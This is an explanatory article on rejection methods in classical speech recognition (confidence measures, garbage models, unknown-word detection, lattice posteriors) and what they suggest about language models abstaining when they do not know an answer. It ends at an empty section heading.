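# What speech recognition's rejection methods teach about getting language models to abstain

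## What does it mean for a recogniser or a language model to reject?

Automatic speech recognition converts spoken language into text or commands. Telephone services, dictation programs and car navigation systems use it, and their designers have to plan for its mistakes. Since the late 1980s, engineers have therefore built recognisers that can reject a whole utterance or a single word in it, which means declining to act on their best guess at what they heard. Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots, and they write text one word or word fragment at a time. A language model makes a similar decision when it abstains, which means giving no substantive answer because it does not know the answer or because the question has none.

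Rejection is a yes-or-no decision, usually based on a number called a confidence measure. *Confidence and Rejection in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Colton, 1997) gives the example of a telephone system that asks whether someone will accept a collect call and listens for "yes" or "no". If the system can attach a certainty to its answer, such as 95% for "yes", the telephone company's analysts can work out in advance the break-even level above which the call should go through. *Confidence Measures in Speech Recognition* (Cox, 2007) defines a confidence measure as a value between 0 and 1 that indicates how likely a word or phrase is to be correct. *Confidence Measures from Local Posterior Probability Estimates* (Williams and Renals, 1999) uses a broader definition, which includes any function that measures how well a model fits some speech, provided its values are comparable from one utterance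 to the next. The scores inside a classical recogniser are not comparable in this way because of how the recogniser picks its words.

### How a recogniser picks its words

*The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2008) reports that almost all large-vocabulary recognisers still used hidden Markov models. Such a recogniser first cuts the sound into short frames. *Confidence Measurement Techniques in Automatic Speech Recognition and Dialog Management* (Fabian, 2008) describes a design in which each frame lasts 20 to 40 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 to 20. The recogniser reduces each frame to a list of numbers (39 in Fabian's experiments) that summarise how the sound's energy is spread over the frequencies. In the formulas below, X is the sequence of these lists for the whole utterance.

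A hidden Markov model represents one speech sound as a short chain of states, typically three, which correspond roughly to the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Each state has a probability distribution over the numbers a frame may contain, and each link between states has a probability of being taken. A state can also loop back to itself, so one model can fit both long and short versions of the same vowel. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the frames and must infer which state produced each one.

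A pronunciation dictionary strings these sound models together into words, and so doubles as the list of words that the recogniser can output. Above it sits either a grammar, which fixes the permitted phrases, or an n-gram language model, which estimates the probability of each word from the one or two before it. (The n-gram model is a distant ancestor of today's language models. It has the same task of predicting the next word, but works from counts of short word sequences.)

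The recogniser then searches this network for the best path, usually with the Viterbi algorithm. For every frame and every state, the algorithm keeps only the best path that ends there. To find it, the algorithm takes the score of each possible previous state, adds the log probability of the transition, and picks the highest total. It then adds the log probability of the current frame given the new state, and stores a pointer to the previous state it picked. After the last frame, it takes the highest final score and follows the pointers back to recover the words. Because it keeps only one path per state at each frame, the computation grows linearly with the length of the utterance rather than exponentially. Many recognisers also save high-scoring alternatives in a lattice, a graph of possible word sequences with their scores.

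### The missing P(X)

In mathematical terms the recogniser wants the word sequence W with the highest probability given the sound. Bayes' rule turns that probability into quantities that the models can supply:

P(W|X) = P(X|W) · P(W) / P(X)

The sound models give P(X|W), the probability of the sound X if someone said the words W. The grammar or n-gram model gives P(W), the probability of the words themselves. P(X), the probability of the sound regardless of what anyone said, is the same for every candidate W. Recognisers therefore leave it out and maximise P(X|W)P(W), which selects the same candidate with much less computation.

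The drawback is that the winning score means nothing by itself. In Colton's illustration, a caller's answer scores −396 against the model of "yes" and −412 against the model of "no". "Yes" wins, but both could be wrong. Colton wanted probabilities instead, such as a 91% chance of "yes", a 4% chance of "no", and 5% for everything else, including the chance that the caller said neither.

The recogniser's search has no "nothing fits" outcome. It must assign every frame of audio to a state in some model, so it turns a cough into whichever word matches best. The longer the word list, the more likely it is that a wrong word will fit well by chance. Colton estimated that with 2,795 randomly chosen words in the list, the best-scoring wrong word would on average score as well as the right one.

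Putting P(X) back means summing P(X|H)P(H) over every hypothesis H about what produced the sound, which nobody can do in full. Fabian describes two approximations. One adds a catch-all or garbage model, which stands for all other speech and noise. The other sums over the competitors in the lattice and yields a posterior probability for each word. A sum over the word list alone reflects competition between words but can't detect input that fits none of them. Suppose that for a clearly spoken "yes" the product P(X|W)P(W) is 90 for "yes" and 10 for "no", in arbitrary units. Dividing by their sum gives "yes" 90%. If both products are a thousand times smaller for a cough, at 0.09 and 0.01, "yes" still gets 90%. With a garbage model that scores 1 in both cases, "yes" gets 89% for the clear answer and 8% for the cough.

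Language models normalise in this restricted way too. At each step a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one whether the question is about the capital of France or the capital of a country that does not exist, and some token always has the highest probability. Unlike the recogniser, a language model outputs proper probabilities, because no term has been dropped from its formula. But they are probabilities of which text comes next, and several phrasings of one correct answer have to share the total. A language model's vocabulary also contains the words "I don't know" from the start, whereas a recogniser for city names has nothing comparable until someone adds a garbage model.

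### Two kinds of failure

*A Comparison and Combination of Methods for OOV Word Detection* (Hazen and Bazzi, 2001) traces the cough and the misheard "yes" to separate deficiencies. A recogniser's models may be too weak to tell competing hypotheses apart, so it makes errors on speech it should handle. Its designers also usually build it for a closed vocabulary, while real callers produce unknown words, half-words and noises. A spoken word missing from that vocabulary is an out-of-vocabulary word. An utterance that doesn't match any accepted phrase is an out-of-grammar input, even if every word in it is in the vocabulary.

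Both kinds can matter even in a simple application. Colton worked with recordings from a census study in which a machine asked callers, "What is your sex, male or female?" The recogniser was right for 98.8% of the answers that contained one of the two words, but 1.6% of all answers contained neither. Out of 1,000 answers, the recogniser therefore misrecognised about 12 and could not have got another 16 right, so better sound models would help with only the 12.

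Hazen and Bazzi tested two ways of detecting recognition errors on Jupiter, a telephone weather service with a vocabulary of 2,009 words. Of their 2,388 test utterances, 13% contained words outside that vocabulary. A generic model of unknown words, which competed with the known words during the search, was better at catching the errors that unknown words caused. A confidence score computed after the search was better at catching recognition errors in general. Hazen and Bazzi then combined the methods, running one after the other, with settings that let through 98% of correctly recognised place names. The combination also let through 40% of misrecognised place names, compared with 55% for either method alone.

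Williams and Renals go further and use confidence to diagnose the cause. If the individual sounds match their models badly, the likely cause is noise or unclear speech. If the sounds match well but the word does not, the recogniser probably has the wrong pronunciation for the word, or the word is not in its vocabulary. Colton saw no need for the distinction in experiments that drew vocabularies at random. An ordinary misrecognition in those experiments was a wrong word that outscored the right one, and the distribution of scores for wrong outputs had a single peak, with no sign of two populations. Colton allowed that this might not hold when the vocabulary is specific to a task, as it usually is in a working system.

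For language models, the corresponding distinction is between a question that nothing in the training data could settle, such as what a private person ate last night, and a question the model can answer but gets wrong, such as a long multiplication with a slip in the middle. This distinction is much harder to draw because there is no list of the questions a language model can answer, whereas anyone can check whether a word is on a recogniser's list.

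### Counting the errors

The basic measures all come from a four-cell table that counts the right and wrong outputs the system accepts and rejects. For example, suppose a recogniser processes 100 utterances, and its vocabulary and grammar cover 80 of them, which are called in scope. It gets 72 of these right and 8 wrong. Any output for the other 20 is wrong, so 28 outputs are wrong in total. The system accepts an output if its confidence measure reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

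| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| Wrong output | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| All outputs | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, is 77%. The error rate among accepted outputs is 9 in 77, or 11.7%, against 28% for a system that accepts everything. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the system rejects, here 4 in 72, or 5.6%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 9 in 28, or 32.1%. This last rate is easy to confuse with the error rate among accepted outputs, which divides the same 9 errors by the 77 accepted outputs instead of the 28 wrong ones.

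The error rate among accepted outputs also depends on what share of all outputs are wrong. If half were wrong instead of 28%, the same false acceptance and false rejection rates would leave an error rate of 25% among accepted outputs. Williams and Renals recommend reporting the two conditional rates because they describe the test independently of the mix of right and wrong outputs. An overall error count can make a useless test look good. If a recogniser hardly ever errs, a test that accepts everything will make few errors.

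The mix of valid and stray answers can also hurt in the other direction. For the census question, Colton trained a small neural network for each of the two words, "male" and "female", to confirm or deny the recogniser's output. On equal numbers of genuine answers and surnames that the recogniser had forced into one of the two words, the networks were right 95.2% of the time. If the 4.8% error rate applied equally to both groups, then among 1,000 real census answers the networks would reject 15 of the 16 stray ones, along with about 47 valid ones.

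Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate (EER) is the value at which the two are equal. For the results in the table, it must lie between 5.6% and 32.1%, at a stricter threshold than the one in use. Researchers like the EER because it reduces the trade-off to one figure. One of Colton's baselines, the recogniser's raw frame scores averaged over the word, had an EER of 32% when each wrong word was the best match among 20 random ones. However, the EER does not determine where to set the threshold. Fabian notes that a telephone bank has reason to be stricter than the equal-error setting.

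The confidence measure itself has two further properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks right outputs above wrong ones. A common metric is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for one that scores at random. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. If a measure is perfectly calibrated, outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

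A measure can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and the reverse. If each of the 100 outputs in the example is given a confidence of 72%, calibration is perfect, but the measure cannot separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Halving every value of a well-calibrated measure preserves the ranking but makes the numbers wrong. Normalised cross entropy, a summary score in speech evaluations, penalises both faults. Discrimination is enough for someone who can tune a threshold on labelled examples, but the telephone company that fixes its break-even level in advance also needs calibration. Yu, Li and Deng, in *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition*, treat calibration as a separate step after recognition, for users who cannot access their recogniser's internals.

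### Abstention and refusal

The same table can be used for language models, with abstention in place of rejection, but it takes more work to fill in. A recogniser that rejects an utterance still has a best hypothesis, which anyone with a transcript can check. When a language model writes "I don't know", there is no answer to check, so evaluators counting false rejections have to get one another way, for instance by asking again with an instruction to guess. An answer that expresses doubt still counts as an answer, so it adds to coverage.

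Refusals on grounds of harm do not belong in the table. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well be able to answer correctly. That can be the reason its refusal is justified, whereas abstaining is a mistake if the withheld answer would have been right. Both are often worded the same way, for example "I can't help with that", so a test that simply counts such phrases would score a model as better at recognising its limits when it had only started refusing more questions about weapons.

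## How did recognisers catch words they did not know?

In the late 1980s AT&T tested speech recognition on live calls at a telephone exchange in Hayward, California. A prompt asked callers who wanted operator assistance to say one of five commands, such as "collect" or "operator", and nothing else. Lee, Rabiner and Wilpon report in *Speech recognition employing key word modeling and non-key word modeling*, a patent first filed in 1989, that 82% of the callers said one of the commands but only 65% said it on its own. The other 17% added other words, as in "Um? Gee, ok I'd like to place a calling-card call". A Spanish telephone news service had the same problem. Poza, de la Torre and colleagues (1991) found in *An approach to automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech* that recognition rates were well below those in the laboratory, mainly because callers spoke fluently when the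 system had asked for single words.

Most recognisers of the period were designed for input that contained only vocabulary words and silence, so they had to match "Gee, ok" to one of the five commands. AT&T's engineers added a garbage model, trained on the other things callers said, so that the recogniser could match speech to it instead of to a command.

### How a garbage model competes

The garbage model in the AT&T system is a hidden Markov model with ten states, like the command models, and differs from them only in its training data. The model for "collect" is trained on recordings of that word, while the garbage model is trained on a pool of stray words, noises and silences. A small grammar then limits the search to sequences with one command and any amount of garbage or silence before and after it.

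The Viterbi search needs no changes, because the garbage model only adds states to the network. For "um, collect please", one path might assign 40 frames to the garbage model, 50 to "collect" and 35 to the garbage model again. Another might assign all 125 frames to "collect". The search picks the path with the higher total score, which also shows where the command began and ended.

A command's model can outscore the garbage model because it is more specific. The garbage model spreads its probability over all kinds of sounds, so it gives a middling score to almost any speech. The "collect" model concentrates its probability on a few sounds in a fixed order, so it scores higher than the garbage model when those sounds occur and much lower when they don't.

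Designers can shift the balance with an entry penalty, a fixed amount that the search subtracts from a path's log score each time the path enters the garbage model. Suppose three stretches of speech get the following scores:

| What the caller said | Score as "collect" | Score as garbage | Garbage, penalty 10 | Garbage, penalty 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Collect", clearly | −400 | −430 | −440 | −470 |
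| "Collect", mumbled | −424 | −420 | −430 | −460 |
| "Gee, ok" | −460 | −425 | −435 | −465 |

The penalty for entering the garbage model acts as a threshold. With no penalty, the recogniser assigns the mumbled "collect" to the garbage model, which is a false rejection. With a penalty of 10, it recognises "collect" correctly and still assigns "Gee, ok" to the garbage model. With a penalty of 40, it recognises "Gee, ok" as "collect", which is a false acceptance.

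Comparing a command's score with a garbage model's score is less sensitive to noise than applying a fixed threshold to the command's raw score. A noisy line lowers both scores, so the difference between them changes less than either score does. Rose's *Techniques for Information Retrieval from Speech Messages* therefore describes garbage models as a "self-normalizing threshold".

### Training the garbage model, or doing without

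Lee and colleagues compared three ways to train the garbage model, each needing less manual work than the one before, and found that accuracy was about the same with all three. They first trained separate models for the most frequent stray words ("um", "please" and "call"), which required someone to mark where each word occurred in the recordings. Next they pooled all stray speech into one model, so that someone only had to mark which parts were commands. Finally they removed the marking and trained the initial garbage model on whole utterances, commands included. The system then used its current models to divide the recordings into commands, silence and other speech, retrained each model on its part, and repeated these two steps until the models stopped changing.

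*Automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using hidden Markov models* (Wilpon, Rabiner and colleagues, 1990) reports that this approach reached 99.3% accuracy on commands spoken alone and 95.1% on commands surrounded by other speech. The vocabulary was five words, as in Hayward. The patent's evaluation made the task easier in one respect, because every test utterance was known to contain exactly one command and the recogniser considered only paths that included one. A system restricted this way can never reject an utterance. Rejection requires a grammar that also permits paths with no command, which the patent's general design includes.

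Rose and Paul built a word spotter for a less restricted task, finding any of 130 keywords in recorded conversation. Any keyword or garbage model could follow any other, and all were equally probable in advance. Each garbage model represented a single speech sound, or phone. On 90 minutes of speech with 480 keyword occurrences, the spotter found 69% of them, with 5.4 false alarms per keyword per hour. Across all 130 keywords, that came to about 1,030 false alarms, compared with some 330 correct detections.

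Phones also let a designer avoid training a garbage model. A recogniser that builds its words from phone models can use the same models to represent other speech, because any word is a sequence of phones. The designer only has to add a loop in which any phone may follow any other. El Meliani and O'Shaughnessy (1995), in *Lexical fillers for task-independent-training based keyword spotting and detection of new words*, describe a system of this type, in which keywords and other speech share one set of phone models. Since none of the training depends on the task, a designer can change the keyword list without collecting new recordings of stray speech.

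### Making the comparison after the search

Utterance verification makes the same comparison once the search has finished. The recogniser first picks a word W for some stretch of sound X. A verifier then scores the same stretch against an alternative model A, which may be a general garbage model or one trained on speech that the recogniser tends to confuse with W. The difference between the two scores is the log-likelihood ratio:

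LLR = log P(X|W) − log P(X|A)

The system accepts the word if the ratio reaches a threshold. In the table above, the ratios are +30 for the clear "collect", −4 for the mumbled one and −35 for "Gee, ok". A threshold of −10 accepts the first two and rejects the last, as an entry penalty of 10 did. The two methods are equivalent because, with penalty c, the recogniser chooses the garbage path when log P(X|A) − c is greater than log P(X|W), which means the ratio is below −c. The alternative model's probability also stands in for P(X), the term that recognisers drop from Bayes' rule.

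A designer can change a verification threshold, or give each word its own, without running the search again. The alternative model can also be more elaborate, since it only has to score the stretches of speech that the search has picked out. But a verifier can only reject words, so if an unknown word has made the search misrecognise the words on either side, rejecting one of them does not correct the others. A garbage path inside the search can prevent such errors.

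A theorem of Neyman and Pearson justifies the ratio in theory. If both models describe their kind of speech correctly, no other test with the same false acceptance rate has a lower false rejection rate. Real garbage models never meet that condition. Rose adds the practical objections that setting keyword thresholds by the Neyman–Pearson criterion requires recordings in which someone has marked each keyword's true occurrences, and that it tunes each keyword separately, without regard to what the system will do with the detections.

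Rose's own system sorted spoken messages by topic, so it learned how much weight to give each keyword's score from its sorting errors. It sorted 62.4% of 120 messages correctly, compared with 50.0% when every detection counted fully. The improvement is probably overstated, because the system learned the weights from the same 120 messages.

### How detailed should a garbage model be?

Lee and colleagues found that one garbage model did almost as well as several, but later experiments with more keywords showed large gains from modelling non-keyword speech in detail. Manos and Zue ran the clearest comparison in 1997, in *A Study on Out-of-Vocabulary Word Modeling for a Segment-Based Keyword Spotting System*. They looked for 61 keywords in spoken requests for flight information. They chose keywords that would let a system fill in a form with the origin, destination, fare and day, and they varied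 only the models of non-keyword speech.

They used word spotting's figure of merit, which is the average share of keyword occurrences that the system detects as its threshold varies to allow from 0 to 10 false alarms per keyword per hour.

| Models of other speech | Figure of merit | Search speed compared with the full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 general model | 61.4% | 23 times as fast |
| 12 general models | 76.5% | 12 times as fast |
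| 18 general models | 79.2% | 12 times as fast |
| 57 phones | 81.8% | 7 times as fast |
| 2,462 whole words | 89.8% | same |

The general models came from grouping similar phones, such as the nasals. The last row is an ordinary large-vocabulary recogniser that transcribes everything and then looks for keywords in the transcript. Going from one model to 57 gained 20 points, and Manos and Zue attribute most of that gain to the finer description of sounds. They attribute the last 8 points to knowledge of the domain. For example, a city name is much more likely after "from" than after a stretch of speech labelled only as garbage. The two effects are not fully separate, because each of the 57 phones had its own probabilities of following the others, which also supplied some context.

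Weintraub's 1993 paper *Improved Keyword-Spotting Using SRI's DECIPHER Large-Vocabulary Speech-Recognition System* had found an even larger gap on flight requests. The figure of merit was 75.9 with about 1,100 other words in the vocabulary, but 48.8 with a single background model made of 60 phones. Weintraub noted that researchers generally believed simple models of other speech were good enough.

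The AT&T result probably reflects an easier task. Each utterance contained exactly one of five commands, so the garbage model only had to mark off the rest of the sentence. In the task with 61 keywords, which could occur anywhere or not at all, any stretch of ordinary speech could cause a false alarm.

Adding detail can also make detection worse. In a second test, on telephone conversations about credit cards, Weintraub added a phone-based background model to a recogniser that already had 6,913 words. The figure of merit fell from 61.6 to 59.9 because the recogniser labelled some keywords as background when they matched their own models poorly. *Modelling Out-of-Vocabulary Words for Robust Speech Recognition* (Bazzi, 2002) describes a similar finding by Asadi and colleagues from the early 1990s. When they built their garbage model from the more detailed phone models used for known words,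 the recogniser mistook known words for unknown ones more often, and overall detection got worse.

These results fit together if rejection depends on how much better a garbage model fits other speech than it fits the keywords. A list of other real words fits other speech closely and usually fits a keyword badly. A free loop of phones can match any word, including the keywords, so something else has to keep it from being chosen when a keyword is spoken.

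### Unknown words in a weather service

Word spotters ignore most of what people say, but in the Jupiter telephone weather service, the unknown words were often the ones that mattered most, such as the name of the caller's town. A bigger vocabulary reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bazzi cites a study by Hetherington which found that more than 1% of words could be unknown even with a vocabulary of over 100,000 words, and that a 1% rate put an unknown word in about 17% of sentences. Adding words can also create new confusions. Jupiter's developers took "Dubai" out of the vocabulary because the recogniser kept confusing it with "good-bye".

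About 2% of the words spoken to Jupiter were unknown to it. Bazzi and Glass, in *Modeling Out-of-Vocabulary Words for Robust Speech Recognition*, report a word error rate of 51% on utterances with unknown words, compared with 10.4% on the rest. (The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.) The recogniser always got the unknown word wrong, and often the words around it too. Callers who used unknown words were also more likely to ask about things other than the weather or to break off mid-word, which explains some of the difference.

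Bazzi and Glass kept the full vocabulary and added one more entry, a generic unknown word made from a loop of phones. Two sets of probabilities restrain the loop. A phone bigram, which gives the probability of each phone after the one before, favours sequences that sound like English. The ordinary word-level language model treats the unknown word like any other, so it can learn that one is more likely after "weather in" than after "what is". For a single word, ignoring context, the recogniser chooses the unknown-word path if some phone sequence U satisfies this condition for every known word w:

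P(X|U) · P(U|unknown) · P(unknown) > P(X|w) · P(w)

The first term on each side measures the fit to the sound. Both sides use the same phone models, so the loop can always fit at least as well as any known word by producing that word's phone sequence. The known word must therefore score higher on the other terms to be chosen. Suppose that the phone bigram leaves about twelve likely choices at each step, that 2% of words are unknown, and that the known word has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A particular five-phone sequence then has a probability of about 1 in 250,000 within the loop, or 1 in 12.5 million once the 2% is included. To be chosen, it must fit the sound 12,500 times better than the known word does. The fit multiplies over dozens of frames, so a truly unknown word can often reach that threshold. An entry penalty raises or lowers the threshold.

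Bazzi and Glass measured the effect on 314 utterances with unknown words and 400 without:

| Entry penalty | Unknown words detected | Known words flagged as unknown | Word error rate without unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (loop closed) | 0% | 0% | 10.4% |
| 0 | 46.8% | 1.3% | 10.7% |
| −1 (a bonus) | 54.4% | 3.2% | 10.8% |

The loop caught nearly half of the unknown words with very little harm to ordinary recognition. But unknown words are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms can make many of the flags wrong. If the rates at penalty 0 held for all of Jupiter's traffic, 1,000 spoken words would include 20 unknown ones, of which the loop would catch 9. It would also flag about 13 of the 980 known words, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

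### Teaching the loop what unknown words sound like

Bazzi reduced false alarms by improving the model of what unknown words sound like. The original phone bigram was trained on transcripts of calls, which are full of words like "the" and "is" that will never be unknown. Bazzi retrained it on a dictionary of about 90,000 words, counting each word once. At a setting that detected 70% of unknown words, the share of known words flagged by mistake fell from 8.5% to 5.3%.

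In *A Multi-Class Approach for Modelling Out-of-Vocabulary Words* (2002), Bazzi and Glass replaced the single loop with eight. They started with grammatical classes such as nouns, verbs and names, and gave each class its own phone bigram. Then they repeatedly moved words to whichever class best predicted their sounds. When 70% of unknown words were detected, the false alarm rate fell again, from 5.3% to 2.9%. Going from one class to two gave most of the improvement. In the example of 1,000 words, the eight-class model would catch 14 of the 20 unknown words with about 28 false alarms, compared with 52 for the single dictionary-trained loop.

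Rules about the form of unknown words helped much less. Bazzi tried requiring unknown words to have a minimum number of phones, which had almost no effect. He also barred the loop from producing the exact pronunciation of any known word, and detection hardly changed. Therefore, when the loop wrongly replaced a known word, it usually used a sequence of phones that matched nothing in the vocabulary.

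Detecting unknown words also helped the recogniser get the surrounding words right. On a test set that mixed utterances with and without unknown words, the overall word error rate fell from 17.1% to 16.4%, even though every detected unknown word still counted as an error. When the detector was set so loosely that it flagged 10% of known words, the error rate rose to 18.7%. On broadcast news, with a vocabulary of nearly 25,000 words, the method cut the error rate from 24.9% to 23.5% at the best setting, although detection was somewhat worse than on Jupiter.

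### Why one detector was not enough

An unknown-word model does little to help when the recogniser confuses two words it knows. Bazzi gives the example of a caller who asks, "what is the weather like in Franklin for tomorrow". The recogniser correctly marked "Franklin", which was not in its vocabulary, as unknown. But it also misrecognised "tomorrow" as "today", a known word that fitted well enough that the recogniser did not choose the unknown-word path. A separate confidence score, computed after the search from ten measurements of the recogniser's behaviour, was negative for "today" and clearly positive for the other known words. With a threshold at zero, the system would reject "today" and keep the rest.

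Hazen and Bazzi found this division of labour on the Jupiter system, and Bazzi gives figures for it. When each method was set to catch 70% of the errors caused by unknown words, the unknown-word model rejected 2.8% of correctly recognised words and the confidence score rejected 5.8%. A low confidence score can indicate that a word is probably wrong, but not whether the cause is an unknown word, a noisy line or two similar names.

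The two methods performed almost equally on the 937 place names in the vocabulary. Callers often asked about places that were not in Jupiter's vocabulary, and the language model gave place names a high probability at that point in the sentence, so the recogniser substituted a name from the vocabulary. Many of the errors on place names were therefore caused by unknown words, and the unknown-word model had more errors to detect.

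Combining the unknown-word model with the confidence score helped the recogniser reject wrong place names. The model ran during the search, and the score then checked the known words that remained. In one example, the unknown-word model used a cautious setting that kept 99.2% of correct place names and let through 71% of wrong ones. Tightening the confidence threshold then removed more of the wrong ones. As mentioned earlier, the best pair of settings cut the share of wrong place names accepted from 55% to 40%.

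Hazen and Bazzi chose that best pair using results on the test utterances, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is. But they also used the early unknown-word model, trained on call transcripts, and later versions were better. The gain was smaller on all words than on place names. The experiment still supports using two detectors, because each caught errors the other missed.

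### Garbage around a whole phrase

The same technique works for phrases. Suppose a car's recogniser accepts "call" followed by a name from the driver's contacts. "Um, call Anna please" is outside that grammar, although the request is clear. The designer can allow optional garbage before and after the phrase, as the AT&T grammar does with a command. A separate path made entirely of garbage lets the system reject utterances that contain no valid phrase, including ones like "Anna call", whose words are all in the vocabulary.

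The pattern's weakness is that the system throws away whatever the garbage model covers. If the driver says "don't call Anna", the garbage model can take "don't" and leave "call Anna", which matches the rule perfectly. A higher entry penalty makes this less likely, but it also makes the recogniser less tolerant of "um" and "please". Designers can instead add common phrases such as "don't call" to the grammar, so that the recogniser handles them explicitly.

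Keyword spotters still used garbage models after large-vocabulary recognisers had become common. *Strategies for High Accuracy Keyword Detection in Noisy Channels*, which reports on a US defence research programme for noisy Arabic and Farsi conversations, describes the typical design as hidden Markov models of the keywords and of all other speech. Wake-word detection is the simplest form of keyword spotting, in which a phone or loudspeaker listens continuously for one phrase and has to ignore everything else. It can tolerate far fewer false alarms than a search through recordings can. Rose and Paul's spotter produced 5.4 false alarms an hour for each keyword, a rate that would wake the device about 43 times in eight hours of background talk.

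## How did recognisers estimate whether a word was right?

To catch confusions between known words, such as "today" for "tomorrow", engineers estimated how likely each word in the output was to be right. One method was to compute the word's posterior probability from the recogniser's lattice of competing word sequences. Another was to train a classifier on measurements such as the word's duration and how well it fitted the sound. Researchers got the best results by including the posterior among the classifier's inputs.

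### Adding up the paths through a lattice

Suppose a caller to a weather service says "in Austin today", and the recogniser keeps the seven links in this table. Each link is a word between two nodes, and a node is a moment when one word may end and another begin. A link's weight, in arbitrary units, combines how well the word fits the sound with the word's language model probability.

| Word | From | To | Weight | Posterior of the link |
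|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | start | node 1 | 3 | 90% |
| an | start | node 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Austin | node 1 | node 3 | 4 | 60% |
| Boston | node 1 | node 3 | 2 | 30% |
| Austin | node 2 | node 3 | 1 | 10% |
| today | node 3 | end | 3 | 60% |
| tomorrow | node 3 | end | 2 | 40% |

The weight of a path is the product of its links' weights, so "in Austin today" has a weight of 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. The lattice contains six paths with a total weight of 100. The four that include "Austin" weigh 36, 24, 6 and 4, which add up to 70, so the word has a posterior probability of 70%.

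Real lattices have far too many paths to list. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000), in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, counted about 10^81 in the lattices for 2,427 stretches of telephone conversation. The forward-backward algorithm gets the same sums without listing any paths. It works through the nodes from left to right and computes a forward sum for each, which is the total weight of all the ways to reach that node from the start. For node 3 this is 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 20. Working from right to left, it computes a backward sum, the total weight of all the ways to get from the node to the end. For node 3 this is 3 + 2 = 5. Every path through a link consists of a way to reach it, the link itself and a way to finish, so:

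posterior of link = forward sum at its start × its weight × backward sum at its end / total weight

For the first "Austin" link, this gives 3 × 4 × 5 / 100 = 60%. The amount of computation grows with the number of links rather than the number of paths.

The posterior of the whole sentence "in Austin today" is only 36%, even though each of its words is more likely right than wrong. A system that used only the sentence posterior might reject everything. The word posteriors show that "Austin" is fairly likely to be right and that "today" is the least certain word.

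### Counting every copy of a word

The lattice has two "Austin" links because the word starts at a slightly different moment after "in" than after "an". This difference doesn't matter to the weather service, so it should add the two links' posteriors. In a large lattice, the same word may have dozens of copies with slightly different start and end times, and each copy can have a low posterior even when the word is almost certain.

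Wessel and colleagues used time to decide which copies of a word to add. At each frame of the audio, they summed the posteriors of that word's links covering the frame. A path has only one word at any frame, so the sum can't exceed 100%. Mangu and colleagues instead turned the lattice into a confusion network, a row of slots that each hold the words competing for one position. Their algorithm first merges copies of the same word that overlap in time, then groups different words, favouring those that sound alike. A slot can also contain an empty entry, whose posterior is the probability that the speaker said no word there. Mangu and colleagues cite experiments by Evermann and Woodland in which the two approaches gave confidence estimates of similar quality.

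### Why the scores need scaling

A hidden Markov model treats the frames of a sound as independent pieces of evidence. But neighbouring frames are very similar, so a long vowel supplies much the same evidence many times. Acoustic scores therefore exaggerate the differences between hypotheses. Recognisers usually compensate by multiplying the language model's log score by a constant, which was 12 in the telephone recogniser that Mangu and colleagues used.

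Dividing the acoustic log score by 12 would give the same winner, because the search depends only on the relative size of the two scores. Posteriors also depend on their absolute size. In Colton's example, a caller's answer scored −396 as "yes" and −412 as "no". If these are natural logarithms and the two words are equally likely in advance, the difference of 16 makes "yes" almost nine million times as probable as "no". Dividing the scores by 12 makes "yes" only 3.8 times as probable, a posterior of 79%.

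Without scaling, nearly all the probability goes to the best path and every word on it gets a confidence close to 100%. Mangu and colleagues tried different scales on separate recordings and got the best results by leaving the language model's log probabilities unchanged and dividing the acoustic ones by 12. (Engineers later used the same operation on neural networks, under the name temperature scaling.)

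### What the lattice leaves out

A posterior computed on a lattice reflects only the competitors that the search kept. To save time, recognisers prune hypotheses that are scoring badly. If the search in the Austin example had pruned "Boston", all the remaining paths would contain "Austin", with a total weight of 70. The posterior for "Austin" would then rise from 70% to 100%, even though the audio was the same.

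Mangu and colleagues warn that lattice posteriors tend to be too high for this reason. A quarter of the slots in their confusion networks had only one candidate left, which implies a posterior of about 100%, but these candidates were right 97% of the time. This error is small, but it grows as a system prunes more heavily.

An N-best list, which contains the N highest-scoring sentences, usually leaves out much more than a lattice. A ten-word sentence with two possibilities for each word has 1,024 versions. A lattice can store them all in 20 links, while a list of 300 sentences omits more than two thirds of them. Mangu and colleagues give an example in which someone said "I'm doing fine" and the ten best sentences had a combined probability of 79%. Those containing "doing" had a combined probability of 49%. Dividing by the 79% total would have raised the word's posterior to 62%.

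The same example shows that word posteriors can improve the transcript as well. The top sentence was "I do inside", with a probability of 16% and all three words wrong. The most probable words in the three positions were "by" (45%), "doing" (49%) and "fine" (28%), so choosing them separately left one error. Mangu and colleagues tested this way of choosing words on two kinds of speech:

| Method | Word error rate, telephone conversations | Word error rate, broadcast news |
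|---|---|---|
| Best whole sentence | 38.5% | 33.1% |
| Word errors minimised on an N-best list | 37.9% | 33.0% |
| Most probable words from the lattice | 37.3% | 32.5% |

About half of the lattice's advantage on the telephone conversations came from more accurate posteriors, and the rest from having more sentences to choose from. The N-best list helped very little on broadcast news, probably because the utterances were about twice as long and the list covered a smaller share of the possibilities.

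Lighter pruning doesn't help with words outside the vocabulary, because they were never candidates. Liu, Tian and colleagues added syllable paths to lattices that had too few competitors in *Background model based posterior probability for measuring confidence*. The syllables act as a garbage model in the denominator of the posterior probability. The method detected 94.3% of out-of-vocabulary words in English and 95.2% in Chinese.

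### How good is the posterior?

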